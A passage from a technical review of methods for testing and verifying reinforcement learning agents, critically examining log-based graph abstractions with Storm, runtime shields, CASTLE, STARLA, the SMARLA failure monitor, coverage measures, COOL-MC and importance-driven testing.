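A path through the graph can join pieces of different episodes, so a violation found by Storm does not prove the policy unsafe, contrary to what Le and colleagues write.

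Suppose a robot's log contains 100 episodes. In 80, it enters a hall by the west door and reaches the goal, and in the other 20 it enters by the east door and hits a wall. If all the states in the hall form one group, the graph has an 80% chance of moving from that group to the goal and a 20% chance of moving to the wall. A check from the west door then reports a 20% risk of hitting the wall and returns the path "west door, hall, wall", which the robot never took. A check from the east door also reports a 20% risk, although every logged episode from there hit the wall.

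An assessor with a simulator can find out whether the agent really follows a path in the model by running it from a matching start state. Vinzent and colleagues' refinement tool makes a similar check before it reports that a policy is unsafe. Without a simulator, the assessor can at least look for one logged episode that contains the whole path.

The unsafe label adds a second uncertainty because it is based on the critic's prediction, not an observed collision. In the example with the danger zone, the start group has a risk estimate of −0.5. The true value cannot be negative, so unless the figure uses a shifted scale, the critic's estimate for that group is off by at least 0.5.

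The search relies even more heavily on the critic, which both selects the starting states and decides what counts as a violation. It is therefore unsurprising that the search recorded its first violation in the first episode on every task. The search alters the selected states before the critic judges them, but the published pseudocode neither checks that an altered state can occur nor puts the simulator into it. A robot position inside a wall would count as a violation if the critic rated it risky enough.

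Le and colleagues cite the distance between the violations and the log as evidence that the search finds new kinds of failure. In Dosing, the average distance was above 49 with the standard setting and 534 when the search could alter a state 20 times per step, compared with 5.8 for DRLFuzz. But the alterations are designed to move away from the log, so large distances are expected. A learned critic also tends to be least reliable far from its training data. The violations may include states that no patient could be in, as well as dangerous situations that nobody had thought of.

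The figure of 94 out of 100 does not measure how often the agents fail in ordinary use, because the runs started from the states with the highest estimated risk and each run ended at its first violation. Le and colleagues compare their search with DRLFuzz and with a search guided by uncertainty alone, but not with random start states, which would have shown how often the agents normally fail.

### What a pass means

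A graph built from logged episodes is not a sound abstraction. It can lack real transitions that the log does not contain, and it can include impossible paths because grouping states joins parts of different episodes. A pass or failure on the graph therefore does not guarantee the same result for the agent itself.

Missing moves are a problem even in groups with plenty of data. Suppose the agent left a group 40 times in the log and never moved directly into an unsafe group. The estimated probability of that move is 0, and Storm treats the 0 as exact. But if the true probability were 7.2%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing 40 safe moves in a row ($0.928^{40} \approx 0.05$), so the log rules out only probabilities above 7.2% with 95% confidence. If the agent passes through this group ten times per episode, a 7.2% probability per visit gives a 53% chance of entering an unsafe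 group from there at least once.

One remedy is an interval MDP, which gives each transition a range of probabilities, as in Bacci and Parker's method. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) describes a method by Suilen and colleagues that learns these ranges from data. In the example, the range would run from 0 to about 7%. The range accounts for the limited number of observations, but not for errors from grouping states that should have been kept separate.

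Le and colleagues offer a guarantee of a different kind. If the agent can violate the property, the probability that both Storm and the search miss this is at most $\delta$. Their proof makes three assumptions:

- The graph over-approximates the states the agent can reach, and every unsafe episode either appears in the graph or begins in a group with a high estimated risk.
- The risk critic is accurate to within a fixed error $\varepsilon_r$ for every state and action.
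- The five networks disagree strongly about anything unlike the log, and fail to do so with probability at most $\delta$.

The first assumption is in doubt. Le and colleagues explain that the search is needed because the graph may omit critical moves, and the way CAPS counts logged steps does not ensure that the graph is an over-approximation.

The second assumption is nearly enough to give the crash probability by itself. If a crash counts as 1 and ends the episode, and the critic does not discount, then $Q_{\text{risk}}$ at the start state is the crash probability. An assessor with a critic accurate to within $\varepsilon_r$ everywhere could read the risk directly from it, without the graph or Storm.

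The third assumption concerns whether the networks recognise an unfamiliar state, but the search also has to reach that state. The bound does not depend on the number of episodes, but in practice a search that starts from logged states may never come near the rare situation in which the agent fails. The theorem shows which properties the components would need, but it is not evidence that a particular agent is safe.

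### The shield that passed the check

Le and colleagues also tried to repair the agents without retraining them. Their runtime shield uses the risk critic to estimate the risk of each action the agent proposes. If the estimate is too high, a second policy, trained to act as differently as possible from an adversary that seeks out danger, takes over for that step. The 2022 paper *Automata Learning meets Shielding* applied a related idea during training, computing shields from environment models learned from episodes.

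With the shield on, Storm found no violations in Navigation2 or Maze, but the guided search still recorded 57 in Navigation2, down from 86, and 63 in Maze, down from 94. Le and colleagues did not test a shield in Dosing, where an overdose takes effect only after a delay and the right moment to intervene is harder to learn.

The search suggests that the shield removed about a third of the failures, whereas the Storm result alone would have implied that it removed all of them. Le and colleagues acknowledge that shielding may help a policy pass the formal check by mistake. A likely reason is that a shielded agent enters dangerous groups less often, so the logs contain few steps from those groups, and most of those steps end well. In the published graph of a shielded agent, the path leads from the start to a group that includes states very close to the danger zone, where the shield steers the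 agent to the goal.

The remaining 57 and 63 violations are also the critic's predictions, and the same critic triggers the shield. If the critic underestimates the danger somewhere, the shield will not intervene there and the search will not record a violation. An independent test would run the shielded agent in the simulator and count collisions.

### Models that tell histories apart

*Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) also begins with logged episodes and clusters, but models the environment instead of one fixed policy. The model is an MDP, so it gives the likely outcomes of actions other than the one the agent preferred.

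The tool CASTLE starts with 2,500 episodes of an existing agent. It first reduces the number of variables, keeping combinations that predict the agent's action about as well as the full state does. It then groups the states by k-means and writes each episode as a sequence of group numbers and actions. Markers identify the start, the goal and failures.

In the next step, an algorithm called IOAlergia arranges all the sequences in a tree in which episodes share a branch until they first differ. It then merges two points of the tree only if a statistical test finds no difference between what happens after them. In the example of the robot in the hall, "hall, after the west door" and "hall, after the east door" have very different outcomes, so with enough episodes they remain separate states of the model even though they belong to the same cluster. With few episodes, the test may miss the difference,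 and the algorithm then merges them.

CASTLE then improves the model over 15 rounds for Cart-Pole and 25 for the other tasks. In each round, a model checker computes the policy most likely to reach the goal in the model, CASTLE runs this policy in the simulator for 50 episodes, and IOAlergia learns a new model from the old and new episodes. Because the model may not match the simulator exactly, CASTLE tracks up to four states that the model could currently be in and weights the policy's choice by their likelihood.

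| Task | States in the log | States in the model | Episodes in which the computed policy reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 500,000 | 213 | 88% |
| Mountain Car | 300,000 | 363 | 42% |
| Acrobot, hand-made features | 210,000 | 472 | 42% |
| Acrobot, automatic features | 210,000 | 482 | 4% |
| Lunar Lander, hand-made features | 560,000 | 1,122 | 81% |
| Lunar Lander, automatic features | 560,000 | 1,100 | 35% |

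The hand-made features took a few hours of work and made a large difference. Acrobot's figures are low partly because of a strict limit of 100 steps; with 130 steps, they rise to 82% and 35%. In Lunar Lander, the unsuccessful policies hovered near the landing site rather than crashing.

These results show that a model with a few hundred states can be good enough to plan with, but not that its probabilities are correct. One policy was the best in its model but succeeded in only 35% of episodes, so the model was wrong somewhere or had lost information that the task requires.

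### Comparing two agents

The peer-reviewed version, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), uses the models for differential testing, which compares two agents in the same situations. A single agent's failure can be hard to interpret because there are some situations where no agent can succeed. If a second agent succeeds more often from the same situation, success was possible and the first agent is worse at handling that situation.

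Muškardin describes the procedure in his thesis. It begins by selecting clusters in which the choice of action matters. The importance of a state is the difference between its highest and lowest Q-value,

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

and the importance of a cluster is the sum over all visits to it in 1,000 episodes. Only one of the two agents needs to have Q-values. For each of the ten most important clusters, CASTLE then refines its model until it has a policy that reaches the cluster reliably. In a test run, this policy drives until it arrives, and the agent under test takes over and either completes the task or fails. If the driving policy never arrives, the run does not count. The two agents take turns, for up to 8,000 runs per cluster.

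The model checker Storm's result on a graph built from logged episodes depends on the graph's accuracy. When the agent is tested in the real simulator, an inaccurate model wastes runs but cannot create a failure, because the simulator determines whether the agent fails.

Muškardin compared publicly available agents that two common algorithms, DQN and PPO, had trained:

| Task | Average reward, DQN | Average reward, PPO | Clusters with a significant difference | Agent that failed more often in them |
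|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 280 | 283 | 8 of 10 | PPO |
| Cart-Pole | 200 | 200 | 6 of 10 | DQN |

In Cart-Pole, both agents always earned the maximum reward, so they would have tied in a ranking by reward. The tests showed that one recovers less well from difficult positions than the other.

The real error rate per cluster is higher than 5%, because the procedure repeats a test with a 5% error rate as the runs accumulate and stops as soon as the difference is significant. However, a false alarm between two equally good agents would be equally likely to favor either one. All eight would agree with a probability of only about 0.8% ($2 \times 0.5^8$), and all six with about 3%, so chance is a poor explanation for the pattern, at least in Lunar Lander.

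An agent that fails more often from these clusters does not necessarily fail more often in use. Muškardin confirmed that both agents also reach the selected clusters on their own, but an agent may arrive there rarely, or at a lower speed than the driving policy did. To estimate the overall risk, an assessor would need to weight each cluster by how often the agent enters it and in what condition. The comparison also only ranks the two agents, and the better one may still be unacceptable.

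Newer tools make this comparison without such a learned model. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Anand, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a black-box tool that separates the agent's mistakes from tasks that even an ideal agent could not complete. Delta, from *Learning from the Test* (2026), looks for crashes and for episodes in which the agent does worse than it could. It needs only recorded states, actions and rewards, but it assumes that the agent and the environment are both deterministic. This excludes agents that sample their actions, as well as environments such as roads where the same manoeuvre can have different outcomes.

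## Do abstract states help tests find more failures?

An assessor can also use abstract states to choose which episodes to run in the simulator, as STARLA does (Zolfagharian et al., 2022, revised 2023). STARLA found more failing episodes than random testing on two small tasks, but the way it confirms failures makes the comparison less equal than it looks.

### How STARLA searches

STARLA merges two states if their Q-values for each action fall in the same bucket. The bucket number is $\lceil Q(s,a)/d \rceil$, the Q-value divided by a chosen bucket width $d$ and rounded up.

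With $d = 1$, a Cart-Pole state with Q-values of 60.3 for left and 57.8 for right gives 61 and 58. A state with 60.9 and 57.2 gives the same numbers, so the two share a group. The search then goes as follows:

1. Run the finished agent from random start states (1,500 episodes in Cart-Pole). Add a sample from the training log (611 episodes), mostly from late in training.
2. For each episode, record which groups it visited, ignoring the order and the number of visits.
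3. Train a random forest to predict from these records whether an episode contains a functional fault. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which learns from a different random sample of the data.
4. Start a genetic search from the random episodes. Its crossover operation takes two episodes that visit the same group and swaps everything from that point on. Its mutation operation slightly changes the cart's position, speed or pole angle at one step and lets the agent continue in the simulator.
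5. Favour episodes with a low total reward, a high predicted probability of failure, or a small gap between the probabilities of the agent's preferred action and its second choice. Archive every episode that passes a threshold on at least one of these scores. Return to step 4, for at most ten generations.
6. Execute the archived episodes and count those that fail.

Crossover takes little compute because it only joins recordings. Suppose one episode enters a certain group at step 80 and ends safely, while another enters it at step 40 and later leaves the track. Crossover joins the first 79 steps of the safe episode to the failed episode from step 40 onward, and the forest rates the result without a simulator run. Until step 6 of the method, it is unknown whether the agent could actually get from the first part to the second.

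### Failures at equal budget

Zolfagharian and colleagues measured testing effort by the number of executed episodes. In Cart-Pole, STARLA's search produced 5,313 final episodes on average over 20 runs and executed 128 mutated ones, for a total of 5,441. A second calculation adds the 1,500 initial episodes to STARLA's total and counts the failures among them. Random testing got the same number of episodes as STARLA in both calculations. In Mountain Car, crossing the left border counts as a fault under a rule the researchers added to the standard task.

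| Task | Initial episodes charged | Budget | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random testing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | no | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | +32% |
| Cart-Pole | yes | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | +25% |
| Mountain Car | no | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | +19% |
| Mountain Car | yes | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | +11% |

The calculation without the initial episodes suits a tester who receives them with the agent, or who ran them in a simulator before moving to real hardware. The other rows suit a developer who starts without those episodes. All the differences are statistically significant.

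Counting episodes leaves out the time the search takes, which was 89 minutes for Cart-Pole and 65 minutes for Mountain Car. Both tasks are simple and fast to simulate, and Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that random testing might do better in such environments because it can run many more episodes in the same time.

Fewer than half of the final episodes in Cart-Pole failed, and about one in six did in Mountain Car (466 of 2,809). Yet the forest correctly classified 97% of the held-out test episodes in Cart-Pole and 99% in Mountain Car. Part of the gap arises because an episode can enter the archive for its low reward or its uncertain actions alone. The agent also cannot follow every joined episode. And a search that favours episodes with a high predicted risk will collect those whose risk the forest overestimates, so high accuracy on ordinary episodes is weak evidence of high accuracy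 on the episodes the search produces.

### Choosing the width of the buckets

The forest's accuracy depends strongly on $d$. In Cart-Pole, the data contained about 250,000 concrete states:

| Width $d$ | Groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 33,574 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 2,269 | 95% |
| 1 | 1,035 | 97% |
| 5 | 134 | 84% |
| 10 | 48 | 79% |
| 100 | 4 | 77% |

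With 195,073 groups, almost every state is in its own group, so a new episode shares hardly any groups with the training data and the forest learns nothing useful. About 65% of the episodes had no fault, so a forest that classified every episode as safe would do just as well. With four groups, the forest has many examples of each, but the groups mix safe and dangerous situations. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose $d = 1$ for Cart-Pole.

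In Mountain Car, accuracy was 99% for every width from 0.5 (83,887 groups) to 1,000 (38 groups). The study used a width of 500, which gives 93 groups.

Those widths are strangely large, though. The agent loses 1 point per step for at most 200 steps, plus around 200 for crossing the border, so the true future reward always lies between about −400 and 0. Buckets 500 wide should therefore put every state in a single group, yet the paper's table lists nine groups even at a width of 10,000. The task has three actions, so two buckets per action would give at most $2^3 = 8$ groups. The Q-values for at least one action must therefore span more than 10,000. Unless the table uses another scale, this network's Q-values are far from correct estimates of future reward.

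The abstract states still let the random forest separate failing episodes from safe ones almost perfectly, so the grouping can work without the theory that motivates it. Under that theory, the grouping merges states that are worth the same to the agent, whereas here the numbers used for grouping seem to identify a state more than they measure its worth.

The best width also differs between agents. For newly trained agents on the same two tasks, Zolfagharian and colleagues later settled on widths of 0.11 and 5 instead of 1 and 500. An assessor has to tune $d$ for each agent, which requires examples of that agent's failures.

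### States that should not share a group

The bucketing rule can group states in which the agent selects different actions, although the STARLA paper states that the agent selects the same action in all states of a group. With $d = 1$, a state with Q-values of 9.6 for left and 9.2 for right shares a group with a state with Q-values of 9.2 for left and 9.6 for right, because all four values round up to 10. The agent pushes left in the first state and right in the second.

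This can happen whenever the values of the two best actions fall into the same bucket. Cart-Pole should produce many such cases, because one push near the centre makes little difference. The task is also symmetrical, so a state on the right half of the track and its mirror image on the left have the same two Q-values in reverse order, at least if the agent has learned the symmetry. When both values fall into one bucket, crossover can join an episode on the right of the track to one on the left.

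A simple fix is to require that states in a group also share the preferred action. In Cart-Pole, this would at most double the number of groups.

Abstract states would not help when the agent gives a dangerous state the same Q-values as a harmless one, as with the icy and the dry bend. Episodes through either state then give the forest the same input, so its predictions can't steer the search towards the dangerous one.

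Zolfagharian and colleagues reply that position, speed and angle varied little within the groups they examined. But those groups appear in rules describing failures and had already proved good at telling failing episodes from safe ones, so the check provides less evidence about the other groups. They also point out that re-execution removes false failures, but it cannot recover real failures that the search missed.

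### What re-execution confirms

To execute an archived episode, STARLA sets the simulator to the episode's start state and lets the agent act. If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded one, STARLA gives it the recorded state instead of the real one. If the agent still doesn't choose the recorded action, STARLA discards the episode.

In the standard Cart-Pole simulator, only the start state is random, so a fixed policy produces exactly one episode from each start state. A joined episode begins where an earlier run of the finished agent began. If the program never swaps in a recorded state, the agent will just repeat that earlier run. So re-executing a joined episode can reveal a new failure only if the agent, at some step, saw a state that it was not in. (Mutated episodes are an exception, because the simulator runs them from the altered state.)

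Zolfagharian and colleagues consider the swap acceptable because real environments are random and real sensors are imperfect. They describe such swaps as infrequent and report that the real and recorded states were usually similar, with a cosine distance below 0.25 in 94% of cases in Cart-Pole and 99% in Mountain Car.

Cosine distance is a poor measure of similarity here. It compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their length, so a cart at position 1.1 and a cart at 2.2 have a distance of zero if the second cart's speeds and angle are also twice the first's. In Mountain Car, velocities are tiny compared with positions and barely affect the result. A car on the left slope moving right (position −1.0, velocity 0.05) and a car on the right slope moving left (position −0.3, velocity −0.05) have a cosine distance of about 0.02, far below the limit.

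A failure that needs a swapped state shows that the agent can fail when its sensors briefly give wrong readings. This is a useful finding about robustness, but the paper criticises earlier testing methods for focusing on robustness instead of on whether the policy meets its requirements. Random testing included no swaps, so some of STARLA's 32% lead may come from the swaps and not from the search. A fairer comparison could give random testing the same number of swaps, or count only the failures that occur without any.

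### Frequent failures and rare ones

In random testing, the Cart-Pole agent failed in 33% of episodes and the Mountain Car agent in 13%, so failures were easy to find in both. The Cart-Pole agent kept the pole up for 124 of 200 steps on average, and the standard reward includes no penalty for leaving the track. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect far fewer functional faults in real agents.

If an agent failed once in 1,000 episodes, 1,500 random episodes would contain one or two failures, so the forest would have to learn about failure almost entirely from the training log. In Cart-Pole, the forest's accuracy declined with fewer than 670 training episodes, about a third of which would have been failures. The experiments therefore leave open whether STARLA helps when failures are rare, which is when testers most need an alternative to random runs.

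The comparison also counts failing episodes, not distinct kinds of failure. Crossover reuses the same recorded endings, so many of the 2,367 failures may be variations on a few accidents.

To describe the kinds of failure, Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees on the groups that episodes visit. Under one rule for Cart-Pole, an episode fails if it visits groups 12 and 23 but never group 5. In groups 12 and 23, the cart is close to the right border and the pole leans strongly to the right, so the agent has to push right to keep the pole up, which drives the cart off the track. In group 5, the cart is also right of centre, but the pole leans less and there is still room to recover. A developer can learn from this that the agent makes its mistake before the cart reaches the border.

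The rules had a median precision of 98.75% in Cart-Pole, meaning that nearly all the episodes they flagged had failed. However, the failing episodes in this test came from STARLA's search and the safe ones from random runs, so the rules could have scored well partly by distinguishing search episodes from random ones.

### Predicting a failure during a run

SMARLA, the monitor from 2023, uses the same groups while the agent is running, so that a human driver or an emergency brake can take over before an accident. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained its random forest on 2,200 random episodes of Cart-Pole (215 unsafe), 2,200 of Mountain Car (279 unsafe), and 4,000 of a highway task (222 unsafe). In the highway task, a car on a three-lane road must avoid collisions for 30 steps.

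After every step, SMARLA updates its record of the groups visited so far, and the forest estimates the probability that the episode will end in a violation. The monitor also computes a 95% confidence interval,

$$\bar p \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of trees, $\bar p$ the average of their estimates and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. It raises an alarm when the upper end reaches 50%. The table shows the results for 1,000 new episodes per task.

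| Task | Width $d$ | Groups | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average step of a correct alarm | Average steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 0.11 | 1,659 | 99 of 99 | 11 | 41.4 | 104.5 |
| Mountain Car | 5 | 13,171 | 132 of 132 | 2 | 21.0 | 74.2 |
| Highway | 0.2 | 136 | 40 of 59 | 46 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The monitor worked very well on the two control tasks. The Cart-Pole agent averaged 193 of 200 steps but left the track in 99 of 1,000 episodes, and the monitor predicted all 99 failures with plenty of time to react. On the highway task, the monitor missed about a third of the collisions, more than half of its alarms were false, and its correct alarms came on average only three steps before the collision.

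One way to reduce false alarms is to wait until the lower end of the interval reaches 50%. In Cart-Pole this eliminated them, but the average alarm came at step 57, and in one episode only eight steps remained after the alarm. Zolfagharian and colleagues also tried counting visits to each group. On the highway, this made predictions more accurate later in an episode but raised false alarms from 46 to 67.

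The confidence interval measures how precisely the forest's average is known. It is not a range for the true probability of a violation, although the paper interprets it that way. The interval shrinks as trees are added, even if the training data stays the same. A thousand trees trained only on dry roads can give nearly the same wrong prediction for an icy one. In practice, using the upper end of the interval works like slightly lowering the alarm threshold.

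The forest learned from complete episodes, in which a missing group means that the agent never reached it. Ten steps into a run, a group may be missing only because the agent has not reached it yet. This further mismatch probably contributes to the poor predictions in the first steps, which Zolfagharian and colleagues attribute to a lack of information.

When the agent enters a group absent from the training data, SMARLA can stop the run or ignore the group. The researchers chose to ignore such groups because there were few of them and the predictions remained accurate. Ignoring them by default is risky in a deployed system, because an unfamiliar group may be the only sign that conditions have changed.

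SMARLA uses Q-values instead of the raw state, on the expectation that the raw state would need a larger and slower model. This is plausible for the highway, which has 15 numbers per state, and for camera images. But a Cart-Pole state has only four numbers, and the evaluation includes no monitor that uses them directly, so it does not show how much the Q-values contribute. SMARLA also must learn from examples of failure. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, collecting 215 unsafe episodes would take more than two million runs.

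### Coverage of abstract states

Testers of ordinary software report coverage, such as the share of code lines their tests have executed. For agents, testers can similarly measure the share of abstract states their tests have visited. *DeepCruiser* (2018) proposed such a measure for recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one input to the next. It groups the network's memory states and measures how thoroughly tests exercise the groups and the transitions between them.

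The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes several criteria for reinforcement learning that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024. These criteria divide the range of states and actions that the agent explored in training into sections and measure the share of sections that the tests reach. One criterion counts combinations of only a few variables at a time. Cart-Pole has four state variables. With ten intervals per variable, there are 10,000 cells but only 600 pairs of intervals from two different variables ($6 \times 10 \times 10$), so a tester can realistically cover all the pairs that can occur. Failures that depend on three or four variables can still go untested.

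Another approach compresses the states before counting them. Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, maps the states from each batch of training episodes onto a plane and counts the occupied cells of a grid. In Cart-Pole, choosing start states from unexplored areas raised this coverage by 19.5% and the reward by 42.3% after 1,000 episodes. But the mapping method, t-SNE, computes a new layout for each batch, so the same cell can represent different states in different batches. Kusari measured coverage during training and did not test whether higher coverage exposes more failures.

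*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) reports both quantities. Its tool, CureFuzz, looks for crashes without using groups. One neural network with fixed random weights converts each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. A poor prediction means the state is unlike those seen before. CureFuzz prioritizes start states that lead to these unfamiliar states, to low rewards, or to very different endings after a small change. The researchers used a grid only afterwards, to measure coverage.

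Coverage percentages depend heavily on how finely the grid divides each variable. For an agent in the driving simulator CARLA, 12 hours of testing covered 8.0% of the cells when each variable was divided into five intervals and 3.4% when it was divided into ten. For the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, the figures were 11% and 1.2%. A coverage percentage therefore means little unless the grid is specified, and many of the uncovered cells may represent states that cannot occur.

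CureFuzz found more crashes than two competing tools for four of the five agents, and its coverage was also the highest or tied for the highest. The fifth case was a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without colliding. There the competing tool G-Model covered about a third as much of the state space (0.021% against 0.059%) but found more than twice as many crashes (185 against 85). G-Model's crashes were mostly near the edge of the playing field, while CureFuzz's were more spread out.

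Coverage of the network's neurons seems to be even less informative. Trujillo and colleagues found no correlation between neuron coverage and reward in a 2020 experiment on Mountain Car, which Zolfagharian and colleagues cite as a reason not to use neuron coverage.

Testers can at least use groups based on Q-values to tell when sampling is incomplete. When Zolfagharian and colleagues ran the Cart-Pole agent, they saw an average of 209 groups absent from the forest's training data and 1,035 known ones. For Mountain Car, they saw 8 new groups and 93 known ones. A tester could keep sampling until new groups become rare. But if the agent's Q-values are the same for a dry bend and an icy one, a single test on the dry bend covers their shared group, so coverage can reach 100% without a test on ice.

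## Can tests in a few states give a guarantee for all of them?

Coverage measures how many states the tests have reached, but it doesn't limit the risk in the others. An assessor with a complete model of the environment can calculate a limit. The model contains every possible outcome of every action, so the only unknown is which action the agent takes in each state, and the assessor can find that out with one query per state. The assessor can query every state the agent can reach and compute the exact risk, or query only the states where the agent's choice matters most and assume the worst action in the rest.

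### Querying every reachable state

COOL-MC queries every reachable state, so the induced chain omits actions the agent doesn't choose and states reachable only through them. The table shows how much this removes. The bridge figures come from *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), and the others from *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the tool.

| Task | States, full model | Transitions, full model | States, chain | Transitions, chain |
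|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 89,506 | 130 | 377 |
| Bridge maintenance | 156,579 | 50.9 million | 27,856 | 227,468 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 by 10 | 1.08 million | 118.6 million | 1.00 million | 29.3 million |
| Collision avoidance, 11 by 11 | 1.89 million | 212.0 million | 1.77 million | 52.4 million |
| Collision avoidance, 12 by 12 | 3.15 million | 359.8 million | 2.99 million | 89.2 million |

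A taxi that follows a fixed policy uses few routes, so fixing the policy removes 97% of the states. In collision avoidance, the agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. The chain for the 10 by 10 grid has exactly $100^3$ states, one for every combination of the three positions, so fixing the policy removes hardly any states and only three quarters of the transitions.

The 11 by 11 grid was the largest that Gross and colleagues could check on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Building the chain took 65 minutes and checking it took 5. For the 12 by 12 grid, COOL-MC built the chain in 110 minutes, but the check failed.

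In the bridge task, an agent maintains three bridges for 20 years and chooses each year from up to 63 combinations of repairs. COOL-MC computed a 3.55% probability that a bridge fails under the agent's policy, compared with zero under the best possible policy. If the agent picks repairs that the remaining budget doesn't cover, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, which here means no repairs. The 3.55% therefore applies to the network combined with this rule. A maintenance department that carried out the affordable part of the plan would have a different risk.

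Some agents draw their actions at random. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, from 2024, keeps every action that has a positive probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ and weights the transitions accordingly:

$$P^{\pi}(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s,a,s')$$

This requires grey-box access, because the assessor needs the action probabilities. COOL-MC's earlier shortcut followed only the most probable action, which can give the opposite verdict. In Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall while avoiding falling objects, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, while the weighted chain gave 1. The property has no time limit, so a small chance of a bad move at each step can make an eventual collision certain.

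The weighted chain is also much larger. In all four of the paper's comparisons, it had as many states as the full model, presumably because these agents give every action at least a small probability. In a small collision-avoidance task, both methods calculated an 84% chance of a collision within 100 steps, but the shortcut took 1.5 seconds and the weighted chain took 22 minutes.

The size of the network doesn't limit the method. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) use language models as policies by turning each state into a text prompt and the reply into an action. The model cannot remember earlier steps, and a fixed random seed ensures that the same prompt always gets the same reply. The result covers only the combination of model, seed, prompt and reply parser they used.

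### Choosing the states to query

Most of the time goes into building the chain, which includes a query for every reachable state. In Crazy Climber, building and checking the full model took 0.4 seconds, compared with 22 minutes for the weighted chain. Using the model to decide which queries are necessary would therefore help.

A high proportion of correct actions does not guarantee that a policy is safe. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, a language model writes the weights of small policy networks and edits them to match a dataset of optimal actions. In one run, the edits raised agreement with the dataset to 98.4% but made the policy violate its safety requirement.

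Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, rank states by how much the choice of action affects safety. Their method, importance-driven testing, computes an upper bound $U$ and a lower bound $L$ on the agent's risk from every state. For safe states, $U_0(s) = L_0(s) = 0$ and

$$U_k(s)=\max_{a\in A(s)}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,U_{k-1}(s'), \qquad L_k(s)=\min_{a\in A(s)}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,L_{k-1}(s').$$

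Both bounds are 1 for unsafe states. The set $A(s)$ contains only the agent's action if the assessor has queried $s$, and all available actions otherwise. The agent's real action is always in $A(s)$, so its true risk lies between the bounds. (Pranger and colleagues work with the probability of staying safe. Their optimistic estimate is $1-L$ and their pessimistic estimate is $1-U$.)

The method repeats four steps:

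1. Compute both bounds for every state.
2. Mark a state as safe if its upper bound meets the limit on risk, and as failing if its lower bound exceeds the limit. Stop if the two bounds are close enough in every state.
3. Rank the states by the difference between their worst and best action, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards:

$$\text{rank}(s) = \max_a L(s,a) - \min_a L(s,a)$$

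4. Query the agent in the highest-ranked states, delete the actions it didn't choose there, and return to step 1.

Here $L(s,a)$ is the lowest possible risk after action $a$ in state $s$. Each deletion can only lower the upper bound or raise the lower one. If the assessor queries every state, only the induced chain is left and the bounds coincide.

### Three junctions

Suppose every episode passes three junctions. A wrong move causes a crash with probability 30% at the first, 5% at the second and 1% at the third, and a right move never causes one. These percentages are the junctions' ranks. With no queries, the agent might move wrongly at all three, so the upper bound on the crash probability is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.95 \times 0.99$, or 34.2%.

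| Queries so far, all with a right move | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 34.2% |
| first junction | 0 | 5.95% |
| first and second | 0 | 1% |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

A single query therefore proves that the risk is below 6%, even though the assessor doesn't know what the agent does at the other two junctions. If the agent makes the wrong move at the first junction, the lower bound rises to 30%, and that query proves that the agent breaks the 6% limit. Starting with the other two junctions would be much less useful, because correct moves at both would still leave an upper bound of 30%.

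The ranking also handles mistakes that are harmless on their own. Suppose a car crashes only if it takes a wrong turn and then fails to brake. The turn starts with a rank of zero because braking would still prevent the crash. The braking decision has a rank of 100%, so the method queries it first. If the car brakes, the turn doesn't matter and needs no query. If it doesn't brake, the turn's rank rises to 100% in the next round. The set of failing states grows backwards from the crash until it includes the last decision that could have prevented it.

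Other methods measure a state's importance by the gap between the agent's scores for its actions. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* does this, as does Muškardin when comparing two agents. An agent that hasn't learned that ice is dangerous may score all actions on an icy bend similarly, so these methods would rank the bend low. Pranger and colleagues compute the ranking from the environment model, so the agent's misjudgement cannot affect it.

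However, their ranking does not account for how often the agent reaches a state. Suppose one episode in 10,000 also passes a fourth junction where a wrong move always causes a crash. This junction ranks first, although it can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the crash risk measured from the start of an episode. That order makes sense for Pranger and colleagues, who want a verdict for every state, but an assessor who only needs the risk from the start should query the 30% junction first.

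### Results on a grid and a drone

In the smallest experiment, an agent moves across a grid with slippery tiles around a pool of lava and must never enter the lava. There are 196 states, one for each combination of 49 cells and four directions. For an agent that had always trained from the same start, the method classified all 196 states with 33 queries, or 17% of the states, and found 145 safe and 51 failing. Querying in random order with the same bounds took almost 196 queries on average.

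The agent may never reach some of those 51 states from its usual start, and in others no agent could be certain of avoiding the lava, so the count does not mean that the agent fails in a quarter of its episodes. A second agent, trained from random starts, was safe wherever safety was possible, and the method proved this in a single round.

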